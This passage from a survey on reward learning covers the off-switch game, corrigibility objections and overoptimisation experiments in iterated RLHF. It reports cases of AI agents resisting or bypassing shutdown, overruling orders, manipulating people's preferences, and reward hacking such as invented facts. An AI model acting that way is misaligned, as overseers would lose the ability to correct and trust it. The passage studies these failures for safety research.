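The counterfactual agent illustrates a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its objective. If it is told to maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write that function itself. The designer can prevent this by asking for the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it would learn nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

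The designer can apply this remedy to any learning process by picking a default policy and defining the objective as whatever the process would have learned under that policy. For the chess coach, the default could be twenty ordinary lessons followed by a morning conversation with the teacher. Questioning the teacher late at night would then give the coach worse evidence about the objective without changing it.

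However, the coach would need a good model of the teacher to predict a conversation that may never take place. The objective would also exclude anything she could learn only from lessons outside the default.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Settling so much in advance is hard to combine with repeated revision. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer reaches the best state by changing the objective at every interval, and the planner never tries to affect her next choice, though a planner that looked further ahead might.

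### The off switch

Switching the planner off is the simplest way to intervene while it runs. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have a reason to allow this. The robot is considering an action worth u to the human, but is unsure of u. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let her decide. If she judges correctly, she allows the action when u is positive and presses the switch when u is negative. Deferring to her is therefore worth

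E[max(u, 0)]

This is never less than E[u], the value of acting, or 0, the value of stopping. It is more than both if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative.

Suppose u is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, while deferring is worth 6 because the human blocks the action when u is −20. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9, so the human's judgement adds only 0.2.

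That small advantage disappears if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she has a 3% chance of deciding wrongly in either case, deferring is worth 0.99 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.03 × 20, or about 9.6, so the robot does better to act without asking. The break-even error rate is about 2%. The less certain robot, with a probability of 0.6, should defer unless she is wrong more than 43% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ²:

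advantage of deferring = σ² · s − |m| · c

Here c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with u. More uncertainty makes deferring more attractive, and a strong expectation in either direction usually makes it less attractive. If lightning triggered the switch, s would be zero and the robot would have no reason to leave it connected.

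Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. A designer also can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything, because it would then be poor at choosing which action to propose. In their simulations, this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

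The game lasts only one round, which removes another reason for the robot to resist shutdown. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post that uses an older name for assistance games, extends the game to 100 rounds. If the robot proposes a harmful action in the first round and the human tells it to shut down, but other actions might be useful, the robot does better to stay on and propose one of them in the next round. Adding a "wait" button fixes this, because the human can then reject one proposal without ending the game, and would order a shutdown only if nothing the robot could do were worth doing.

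Longer plans are also harder to judge, so the person overseeing the robot is more likely to make mistakes. Asking about one small step at a time makes each decision easier, but a household robot would then need permission to pick up every mug. If the person's answers take time, the robot's best strategy is to skip some questions. According to the post, these failures tend to be mild, and the robot usually pauses or looks for more information rather than carrying out the rejected action.

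### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about u only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, develops this into a general objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has defended.

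In the article's example, a machine has three equally likely candidates for the true objective. It starts to pursue the first, sees people moving towards the off switch, and concludes that the first candidate is wrong. The other two are now equally likely. Suppose a compromise between them would score 5 under either, while people left to themselves would score 6 under the correct one. The machine then prefers shutting down to compromising. But if it could score 10 once it knew the correct objective, it would do better to resist shutdown, study people until it knew, and then act. Shutting down is better only if resisting and studying people would reduce that score by more than 4 points.

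Making the true objective impossible to learn from people's behaviour does not help. The machine has a reason to defer to people only because it expects them to act on the true objective, and if they do, it can learn that objective by watching them. If their behaviour carried no information about the objective, the machine would have no reason to let them take over and would maximise the average of the remaining candidate objectives.

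If the correct objective is on the list, people end up with 10 instead of 6, and the agent's resistance to shutdown does them no harm. The objection matters when the correct objective isn't on the list. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to stop it by arguing that it still doesn't know which colour they like. It asks them, learns that they like red, and carries on with red paperclips.

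The chess coach could reach the same position if it became certain of a false conclusion, as it did when the teacher cared about enjoyment. Suppose it is sure that its next move is worth +10 to the teacher. It then gains nothing by deferring to her, and if she might stop it by mistake, it expects to lose by deferring. If she does press the switch, the coach treats that as such a mistake.

### When the error is in the code

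A programming mistake can have the same effect. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a game in which the human's θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is either +2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. One time in ten, the robot's reward function has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky action no matter what she says or what it learns about her.

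The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game's expected value is negative whatever she does. An off switch does not help if the robot can choose whether to obey it.

Carey then makes the robot obey the switch automatically. The human can order the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. The human gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can bypass the state in which the switch works, it will, and the large losses return.

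Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably solve this. If the reward is large, a working robot shuts down too, and the human gets nothing. Carey also tried giving the robot a reward exactly equal to what it would have expected to receive by continuing. This left it indifferent to the switch, so the slightest benefit from avoiding the switch was enough to make the robot avoid it.

The robot also cannot be relied on to detect its own error. Under an earlier proposal, it follows orders for a trial period and afterwards acts on its own judgement only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey describes a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It predicts the orders perfectly during the trial, because it sees the human choose the action with that name every time, but it performs the bad version once the trial ends.

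Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on a small, separate module that programmers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a related conclusion. It considers environments where an agent can switch itself off for a reward of zero, or tamper with its reward so that it stays at a high constant value forever. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet a standard set of five criteria for accepting correction in all such environments. The paper instead proposes separate safety objectives that take strict priority over the task. Designers would have to get those objectives right in advance, but the objectives might be much simpler than a full description of what a person wants.

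### Replies to the objection

Stuart Russell, who helped to develop assistance games, debated the objection with Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell argued that continuing to observe people is an action, so the off-switch result applies to it. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. If it might use scarce resources or block a railway line, the machine cannot be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask. Yudkowsky replied that the machine will stop learning when it no longer expects useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that a machine that foresees this will protect itself now so that it can act later.

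Russell's second argument was that a machine could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better one. Even if they had left out the true objective, a close substitute might be good enough. If maximising the substitute gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine.

This is right if the substitute produces similar results, but in Marklund and colleagues' stepping-stone example, a nearly correct reward function produced terrible results. Yudkowsky similarly believes that every learning rule anyone can currently write down would settle on an objective so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. Neither the off-switch theorem nor Carey's games can show how likely that is.

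Russell also rejected the complaint that assistance games merely replace the problem of writing down human values with that of writing down how to learn them. He compared this to finding the square root of an enormous number, where writing a correct algorithm for square roots is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning values would probably be much simpler than the values themselves, but he argued that if the rule contained a mistake, the machine would not let anyone edit it.

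Some other defenders of assistance games think the objection is misdirected. If a machine resists correction because its hypothesis space or feedback model is wrong, they argue, the problem to solve is that error. They are right about the cause, but an off switch is meant to protect against errors that nobody has found.

The two sides disagree about how likely such errors are and how much harm they would do. Uncertainty about which hypothesis is true gives a machine a reason to accept correction on that question, but no reason to let people replace the whole set of hypotheses or the rule for choosing among them. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes what is missing as something like humility. The machine would have to accept that its whole formula for learning from people might be wrong, in a way that it cannot treat as another hypothesis with a probability.

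### When people's wants can change

In the basic assistance game, θ is fixed before the first move, so the robot's learning is uninfluenceable if its model is correct. But real people can change their minds, and a planner may be able to cause those changes.

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, another forum post, describes a robot that can start by manipulating the human, such as by drugging her or exposing her to effective propaganda. If it does, she pursues one objective, and otherwise another. The robot may explain both outcomes with a single θ, under which she always wanted the first objective if manipulated and the second if left alone. On this account, the robot has only learned a fixed fact about her, but in practice it will choose whichever objective it finds easier to satisfy.

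*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function depends on his state of mind, which the system's actions can alter. In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the system scores every step by what Bob wants at that moment, its total reward returns to zero on the second showing and is positive from the third onwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

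They also proved a general result for cases in which a system can make a single, permanent change to a person's reward function. A system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the best long-run average reward is higher with it than without it.

Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but leaves others. For example, clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it.

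The designer could instead score everything by what the person wanted at the start. The system would then leave Bob alone. But if it first measured his wants after he had become a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him that way, and would convert him again if he recovered. Measuring again later would not necessarily help, because by then he would ask for the same thing.

Scoring by what people initially wanted can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet but hates it. The assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

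Scoring by what people want at the end allows even more influence, since their earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF close to this, because people judge a response after reading it, which can reward flattery. They compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful.

A rule against all influence would exclude much of what people want from a teacher or a therapist. A pupil might hate endgames but come to love them after a month of practice. With suitable numbers, this case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, although most people would call the pupil's case teaching and Bob's manipulation. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers may not be able to tell from a problem's structure which reward function should count, so they have to make that choice themselves.

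One of the eight objectives is meant to avoid the choice by allowing a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. A chess coach that followed this rule could never teach endgames to a pupil whose numbers were the same as Bob's.

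## Simulations in which the true objective is known

A researcher can replace the chess teacher with a program that scores every game for how instructive it is and uses those scores to answer the coach's questions. The coach receives only the answers, but the researcher also has the scores and can measure exactly how well the coach serves the intended objective, which nobody can do with a real teacher. Armstrong and colleagues used this method in their gridworld runs, and AssistanceZero trained with simulated partners. Simulations can also test loops that are too complicated for the proofs, especially those in which the planner and the reward modeller are both neural networks.

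### Frozen and updated reward models in video games

The first large tests date from 2017 and 2018 and used far weaker programs than today's. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes at once. The first trained an agent in a simulated robot or an Atari game to maximise the reward predicted by a reward model. The second showed a judge pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. The third fitted the reward model to all the judgements so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with an allowance for random answers. In the runs with a simulated judge, a program preferred whichever clip had earned more of the true reward, such as points in the game.

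Agents trained with 700 judgements did nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as agents that received the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In *Pong*, 3,300 judgements were enough to match or come close to ordinary training, but in *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* the agents never matched ordinary training.

Christiano and colleagues then collected all the judgements at the start of training instead of throughout it. The agents did much worse, even with the same number of judgements. In *Pong*, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. An untrained agent rarely scores, so early clips may have taught the reward model a lot about losing points but very little about scoring.

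In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 judgements. They then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The frozen model did not help significantly in any game, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did far worse than those whose reward model had kept learning. The new agents had found behaviour that the frozen model overrated, so their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed.

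Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen. When the model kept learning, the judge could mark down exploitative behaviour as soon as it became common. Scores still dipped at times, especially when some judgements were wrong.

These results concern behaviour that the reward model overrates. A planner seeks out such behaviour, so the judge sees it and can correct the model. The planner avoids behaviour that the model underrates, so those errors go uncorrected, as in the decoy examples of Slivkins and colleagues. Good behaviour can also go unjudged because the agent never discovers it. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents made no progress from judgements alone, and needed demonstrations by an expert player to produce behaviour worth approving.

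### The written reward as evidence

Continual updating requires a judge who keeps answering. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, looked instead for extra information in the reward function that a designer has already written. Their robot treats this function as evidence about what she wants, and interprets it in light of the situations for which she wrote it. They assume that she is more likely to write a function if it leads to behaviour she likes in those situations:

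P(written function | true objective) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

This is the Boltzmann model again, with reward functions as the options. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true objective.

Suppose a designer writes a reward function that rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and penalises it for crossing grass. She has tested the robot only on maps of grass and dirt, and the function has no penalty for lava because she never thought of lava. A lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour on those maps, so her function is no evidence about whether she minds lava. If the robot began with a 10% probability that the true penalty for lava is 10 points, that probability stays at 10%.

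This uncertainty does not protect the robot if it maximises expected reward. If a short cut through lava saves 3 points of travel time, its expected gain is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7, or 2 points, so the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their planner risk-averse. It samples objectives from the robot's beliefs and looks for a route that does well even under the worst of them. If the sample includes the lava penalty, the short cut scores −7 in the worst case, and the robot goes round the lava.

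"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that took the written reward function literally ran into lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. In another version, two sensors always agreed during training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The literal robot went to the lava, while the robot using inverse reward design chose the target that both sensors recognised.

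A harder version gave the robot only 50 raw measurements of each square and no category for lava. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a weighted sum of these measurements. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and targets, and which might label lava as a target.

A risk-averse robot avoids even unfamiliar things that the designer would love, such as a pot of gold. Its behaviour also depends on what counts as zero reward. If the designer uses the starting position as the reference point, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. The hypothesis space must contain the true objective or something close to it. If Lavaland described terrain by its colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of those values would capture what the designer wants.

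### Judging behaviour before it happens

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot's uncertainty would be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a system that asks about imagined behaviour before any agent acts on the learned reward. They call it ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It first explores at random to learn what its actions lead to. It then composes sequences of behaviour and asks the designer to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds of sequence:

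- those on which several reward models disagree most, where an answer is likely to change the estimate
- those with the highest predicted reward, which reveal behaviour that the model overrates
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which provide examples of danger
- those least like anything the designer has already labelled.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started in the lower left corner during training, but in the upper right, near the trap, after deployment. When the simulated designer could label only what agents did during training, she never saw the trap, and 75% of the deployed agents' runs failed. With ReQueST, the reward model classified every unsafe state in the test data as unsafe, and the deployed agent never entered the trap.

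ReQueST therefore helps catch the underrated or undiscovered behaviour that the Atari loop tended to miss.

The navigation test favoured this approach, however, because Reddy and colleagues deliberately designed it so that ReQueST had to ask about sequences that could not happen during training. Their simulated designer could label these as easily as any others, but a person might find an impossible sequence hard to interpret. In *Car Racing*, a video game that uses images instead of coordinates, ReQueST did best when it asked only about realistic sequences. The initial random exploration can also lead the agent into unsafe states, although one round can serve for many later tasks.

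### A robot that overrules its orders

A reward modeller can also learn from orders, and decide that some of them are mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared such a robot with one that always obeys. On each turn of their simulation, a human orders one of ten actions, which she chooses as the Boltzmann model describes. Her reward is a weighted sum of ten features of the action, and the robot tries to infer the weights from her orders.

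"Should Robots be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that if a human makes mistakes and the robot's model of her is correct, a robot that makes the best use of its estimate of what she wants does better than one that always obeys. In the paper's simulation, the robot that inferred her objective obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only her good orders. A more careless human eventually gained more from having this robot instead of an obedient one, but the gain took longer to appear because her orders contained less information about her objective.

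Milli and colleagues then changed which features the robot knew about. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it should have, but it eventually gained as much as a robot with the right ones. A robot with missing features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than one that followed every order, because it treated orders that depended on a missing feature as mistakes and overrode them. Similarly, a chess coach with no concept of enjoyment would overrule a teacher who asked for a wild gambit because the pupil loves them.

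These results favour a hypothesis space that is too large over one that is too small. Skalse and Abate's theorems imply extra sensitivity to a wrong feedback model, but this hardly arises here because the simulated human made exactly the kind of mistakes that the robot expected. Even a wrong β made no difference to a robot that used the weights under which the human's orders were most likely.

Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. Suppose the robot sees a single order and chooses the weights that explain it best. With ten random actions and ten features, each action is the best under some set of weights, so the robot should agree with the order. With only two features, several of the ten actions will usually not be best under any weights. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks whether the weights fitted to each order alone would have led it to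 choose the same action. If they often would have led to a different one, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing, and just as well when they were not. Obedience is a good fallback only if the orders are reasonably good.

### Repeating RLHF against a gold reward model

In RLHF for language models, the model being trained, called the policy, takes the planner's place and usually learns from a reward model that stays fixed during training. Overoptimisation begins when higher scores from that reward model come with worse results on the intended objective. To measure it, researchers replace human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They use its preferences to train a smaller proxy reward model, train the policy against the proxy, and then score the policy with the gold model. The textbook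 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) with showing that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold score.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeating the whole process solves this problem. Their gold model has 7 billion parameters, the policy has 410 million, and the proxy reward models have 70 million or 160 million. Each experiment ran for four rounds, and they usually repeated it with eight random seeds. A round had three steps:

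1. The current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them.
2. A new proxy reward model learned from these choices, and in some versions from those of earlier rounds.
3. The policy trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps, with a small penalty for moving away from its starting point.

Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's responses to 2,000 new instructions with both reward models. They also measured the KL divergence between the policy and the original model to gauge how far training had changed the policy's behaviour. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and became negative once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time still had positive gold scores at that divergence.

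The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and the best gold scores rose. The gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version. Average scores did not show the whole problem. Even in later rounds, the spread of proxy scores began to differ more from the spread of gold scores when a policy moved far enough from the responses used to train its reward model.

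The results depended on what each round kept from earlier ones:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which preferences train the new reward model | All so far, an equal sample from each round, or only the latest | Using all of them worked best |
| Which reward models score the policy | The latest, an average of all so far, or the lowest score from any of them | Little gain from combining small models; more with 160 million parameters |
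| Where the policy starts | The original model, the latest policy, or a blend of earlier policies | Starting from the original was most reliable |

The preferences need to be recent as well as numerous. When each reward model learned only from the latest preferences, the number of instructions was the same in every round, yet policies did much better in the fourth round than in the first. Pooling preferences from all rounds improved the policies further. By the fourth round, the pooled data contained four times as many preferences and came from four different policies, so the experiment does not show whether the number of preferences or their variety mattered more.

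The policy's starting point mattered because a better reward model did not necessarily repair a policy that had already overoptimised. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the responses, which gives later training less to learn from. Blended policies improved steadily on average, but those that had overoptimised badly did not recover either.

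A chess engine that runs a new search at every move would not have this difficulty, because it would use a corrected reward function immediately. A trained policy has to unlearn its old behavior. Going back to the original model avoids this, but it does not undo anything the policy has already done.

Wolf and colleagues also explain why convergence is not guaranteed. They call a reward model "performatively stable" if training a policy against it, then retraining it on that policy's responses, gives the same reward model. An earlier theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's behaviour. RLHF generally fails this condition, since a small change in reward can make a very different policy the best one. Even a stable reward model need only be accurate for the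 responses its own policy produces, so it could still underrate a better response that the policy never gives.

### When retraining is not enough

Several studies from 2026 examine reward models that keep changing while the policy trains. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generation, argues that optimisation itself leads the generator to produce kinds of video that a fixed reward model has learned nothing about. The paper therefore continually refits the reward model on the generator's current output.

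Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, found that such retraining can fail even when every label is correct. In one simulation, an action is a point in ten-dimensional space, and the true utility has a single sharp peak. A small neural network learned to predict utility from the 50 most recent actions. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary loop first approached the peak and then drifted away from it. Such failures were particularly likely when the model was misspecified, meaning that the network was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger network often did much better. As with the coach that chose its own questions, the planner's actions affect what the reward modeller learns, which may then mislead the planner about where to go next.

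Gauthier and colleagues argue that the ordinary planner is short-sighted because it ignores how its actions will change the next reward model. They derive a correction for this. In a simplified form, for a reward model that learns from the true utility U, it adds the following to the predicted reward r of each response:

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

The factor ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on a response would change the model's prediction for it. The correction lowers the reward for overrated responses and raises it for underrated ones, with the largest adjustments where training would change the prediction most. With this correction, the simulated planner settled at the peak.

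The true objective, U, is unknown in practice, so a second version estimated the error from how the reward model's predictions had changed at its last update. The tests of both versions used a language model with a billion parameters and treated another model's preferences as the true ones. A third model then compared each version's answers to 817 questions with those of a model trained in the ordinary way. The version that used the true preferences won 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. The version that did not need them won 55%, and 374 of its 817 comparisons were ties, so its benefit was modest.

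In the career example, a planner that anticipated its effect on the learned reward used this foresight to manipulate the result. Here the same foresight helps because the planner cannot change the labels, which always reflect a fixed true utility. Gauthier and colleagues note that their full correction gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them. If the planner could mislead the judge, this bonus might encourage manipulation.

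Retraining can also change too little. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Most responses came to contain patterns that the reward model favoured. Retraining the reward model on the patterns the researchers had found did not stop the exploitation, and the model's accuracy on test data rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Explicit penalties for these patterns, updated during training, worked better, but they can cover only patterns that have already appeared in the responses.

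The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also raises the concern that a policy and a reward model that keep adapting to each other may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to see.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach, using the agent's current estimate of the objective to decide which experience it learns from. For each new piece of experience, the agent compares the policy it would have if it learned from that experience with the policy it would have otherwise. It accepts the experience only if the first policy scores at least as high under its current estimate. This reduced reward hacking in several gridworlds and simulated robots. The agent needs some initial data free of reward hacking, from which it can learn what the designer intended. If its initial estimate is wrong,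 the rule could make it reject the experience that would correct the estimate.

### Longer training and stronger optimisation

A reward model that works well with a weak optimiser may fail with a stronger one. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of optimising policies with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters. One was to select the best of 256 responses according to a fixed proxy reward model, and the other was reinforcement learning. For one combination of policy and reward model, formatting such as headings and lists accounted for 35% of the exploitation under reinforcement learning and none of it under selection. Unlike selection, reinforcement learning can teach the policy to write responses it did not already produce.

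By the end of reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The behaviour the policies learned depended on the proxy's particular errors. One proxy rewarded confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about non-existent studies, laws or towns in at least 97% of tests. Another rewarded the appearance of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the policy. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

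They also tried checking some responses with the gold model during training. A checked response received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by too much. They held constant the probability of a check multiplied by the size of the penalty. The policy's win rate, as judged by other models, was about 4 percentage points higher with checks on 20% of responses than with checks on 2% and penalties ten times as large. Rare checks with large penalties were barely better than no checks. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer also gets better results by intervening often, before the planner has gone far.

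In a follow-up from the same group, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a short test can be. They took six policies that had already trained for 600 steps and trained each for another 200 steps, separately with each of nine reward models, making 54 runs. One was a control that reproduced the original reward model's judgements. The others raised or lowered the reward for headings and bold text, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources.

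The effect of each edit on the policy's behaviour was forecast before the runs. The forecast change in a feature such as length was proportional to the feature's covariance with the change in reward, across different responses to the same prompt. For example, if an edit raises the reward for long responses more than for short ones, the policy should write longer responses. The forecasts got the direction right for all 20 of the changes on which the six policies' forecasts agreed, and explained 82% of the variation in how the edits changed behaviour. These figures exclude two edits that made length grow uncontrollably, so that 48% and 30% of responses reached the maximum.

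The same method also ranked the edits by their predicted effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward. The ranking was almost perfect over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 it had reversed. A designer who chose an edit after a short trial could therefore have picked one of the worst. The ranking held for the three real upgrades of the reward model tested, so short trials are not always misleading.

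Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which proxy and true reward diverged more as the optimiser became more capable. The policies in their own experiments, and in those of Wolf and colleagues, have fewer than 2 billion parameters. Far more capable policies may find exploits that these could not.

### What a simulated designer leaves out

A gold model always gives the same response the same score, whereas human teachers are less consistent, get tired and change their minds about what they want. Ibarz and colleagues measured part of the difference between simulated and human feedback by running their Atari experiments with both. Human judgements worked about as well as simulated ones in most games and better in *Beamrider*, but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. The judges often approved of clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful, and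 the agent then got stuck repeating the same useless movements. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the judges also penalised dying, which the game score does not.

Human judges have some advantages over simulated ones. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues with the driving game *Enduro*, human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, while the simulated judge gave no credit for an attempt until it earned points. Agents trained on the human judgements did better than agents trained on the actual score.

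Gold models also make mistakes. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the gold reward was the average of two models, which agreed on 91% of a set of test pairs. Three outside judges agreed with the gold reward on 85% to 87% of the pairs. Because the proxy learns from the gold model's choices, it may inherit some of these mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, so it appears to be an improvement in the experiment. The gap between proxy and gold reward therefore doesn't include any gap between the gold model's judgments and people's.

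A policy can mislead a person in ways that would not affect a gold model, such as by flattering her into rating the next answer more generously or by changing what she wants. Retraining corrects exploits in these simulations only because the judge recognises them. If the chess coach learned to make dull games seem instructive, the teacher would approve of them, and each round of retraining would reinforce the error in the reward model.

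## Experiments with people helped by a planning assistant

Real people are less predictable than simulated ones, so an assistant that does well with a simulated designer may fail with a human. Researchers can test this and still know the true objective if they give each person a goal and hide it from the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero, their extension of AlphaZero, this way in the building game *Minecraft*.

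### A house that the assistant cannot see

A human and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Only the human can see the plan of the house they are building. On each turn, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal and loses a point for each wrong one, no matter who made it.

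Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Here there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, too many for any program to list and apply Bayes' rule to each. However, houses tend to resemble one another, so the assistant can infer a lot from a few of the human's moves. It can dig out a foundation with very little information about the plan, but it needs detailed information to add the final decorations.

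Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects, without planning ahead. The resulting assistant did not help. Early in training, most of its placements were wrong, and the reward it shared with the human also depended on the human's moves, so it mainly learned to build little or nothing. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

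### Planning with a predicted goal

AlphaZero's tree search needs to know what each move leads to and how much reward it earns. In the building game, both depend on the hidden plan, which determines the reward and guides the human's next move. AssistanceZero therefore predicts them. A neural network with a memory reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

| Output | What it estimates | What training compares it with |
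|---|---|---|
| Policy | How promising each of the assistant's actions is | The choices the tree search made |
| Value | The total reward still to come | The reward that actually followed |
| Goal | The type of block the plan has at each position | The real plan |
| Human action | The human's next move | The move the human actually made |

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms, four of which measure the errors in these outputs. The fifth penalises the network if its estimate of the goal for a past situation moves too far from its estimate at the time. Laidlaw and colleagues added this term because the network tended to overfit to the houses it had most recently been trained on. Without the term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18% in one comparison, although the margins of error overlapped. The assistant contributed nothing to the building when the network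 had no memory.

Suppose the assistant has built the walls one row too high, and the human breaks a block in the top row. Given this move, the network lowers its estimated probability that each neighbouring top-row block belongs in the plan from, say, 70% to 10%. The assistant gains a point for breaking a block where the plan has air and loses a point for breaking one that belongs. Its expected reward for breaking a neighbouring block therefore rises from 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

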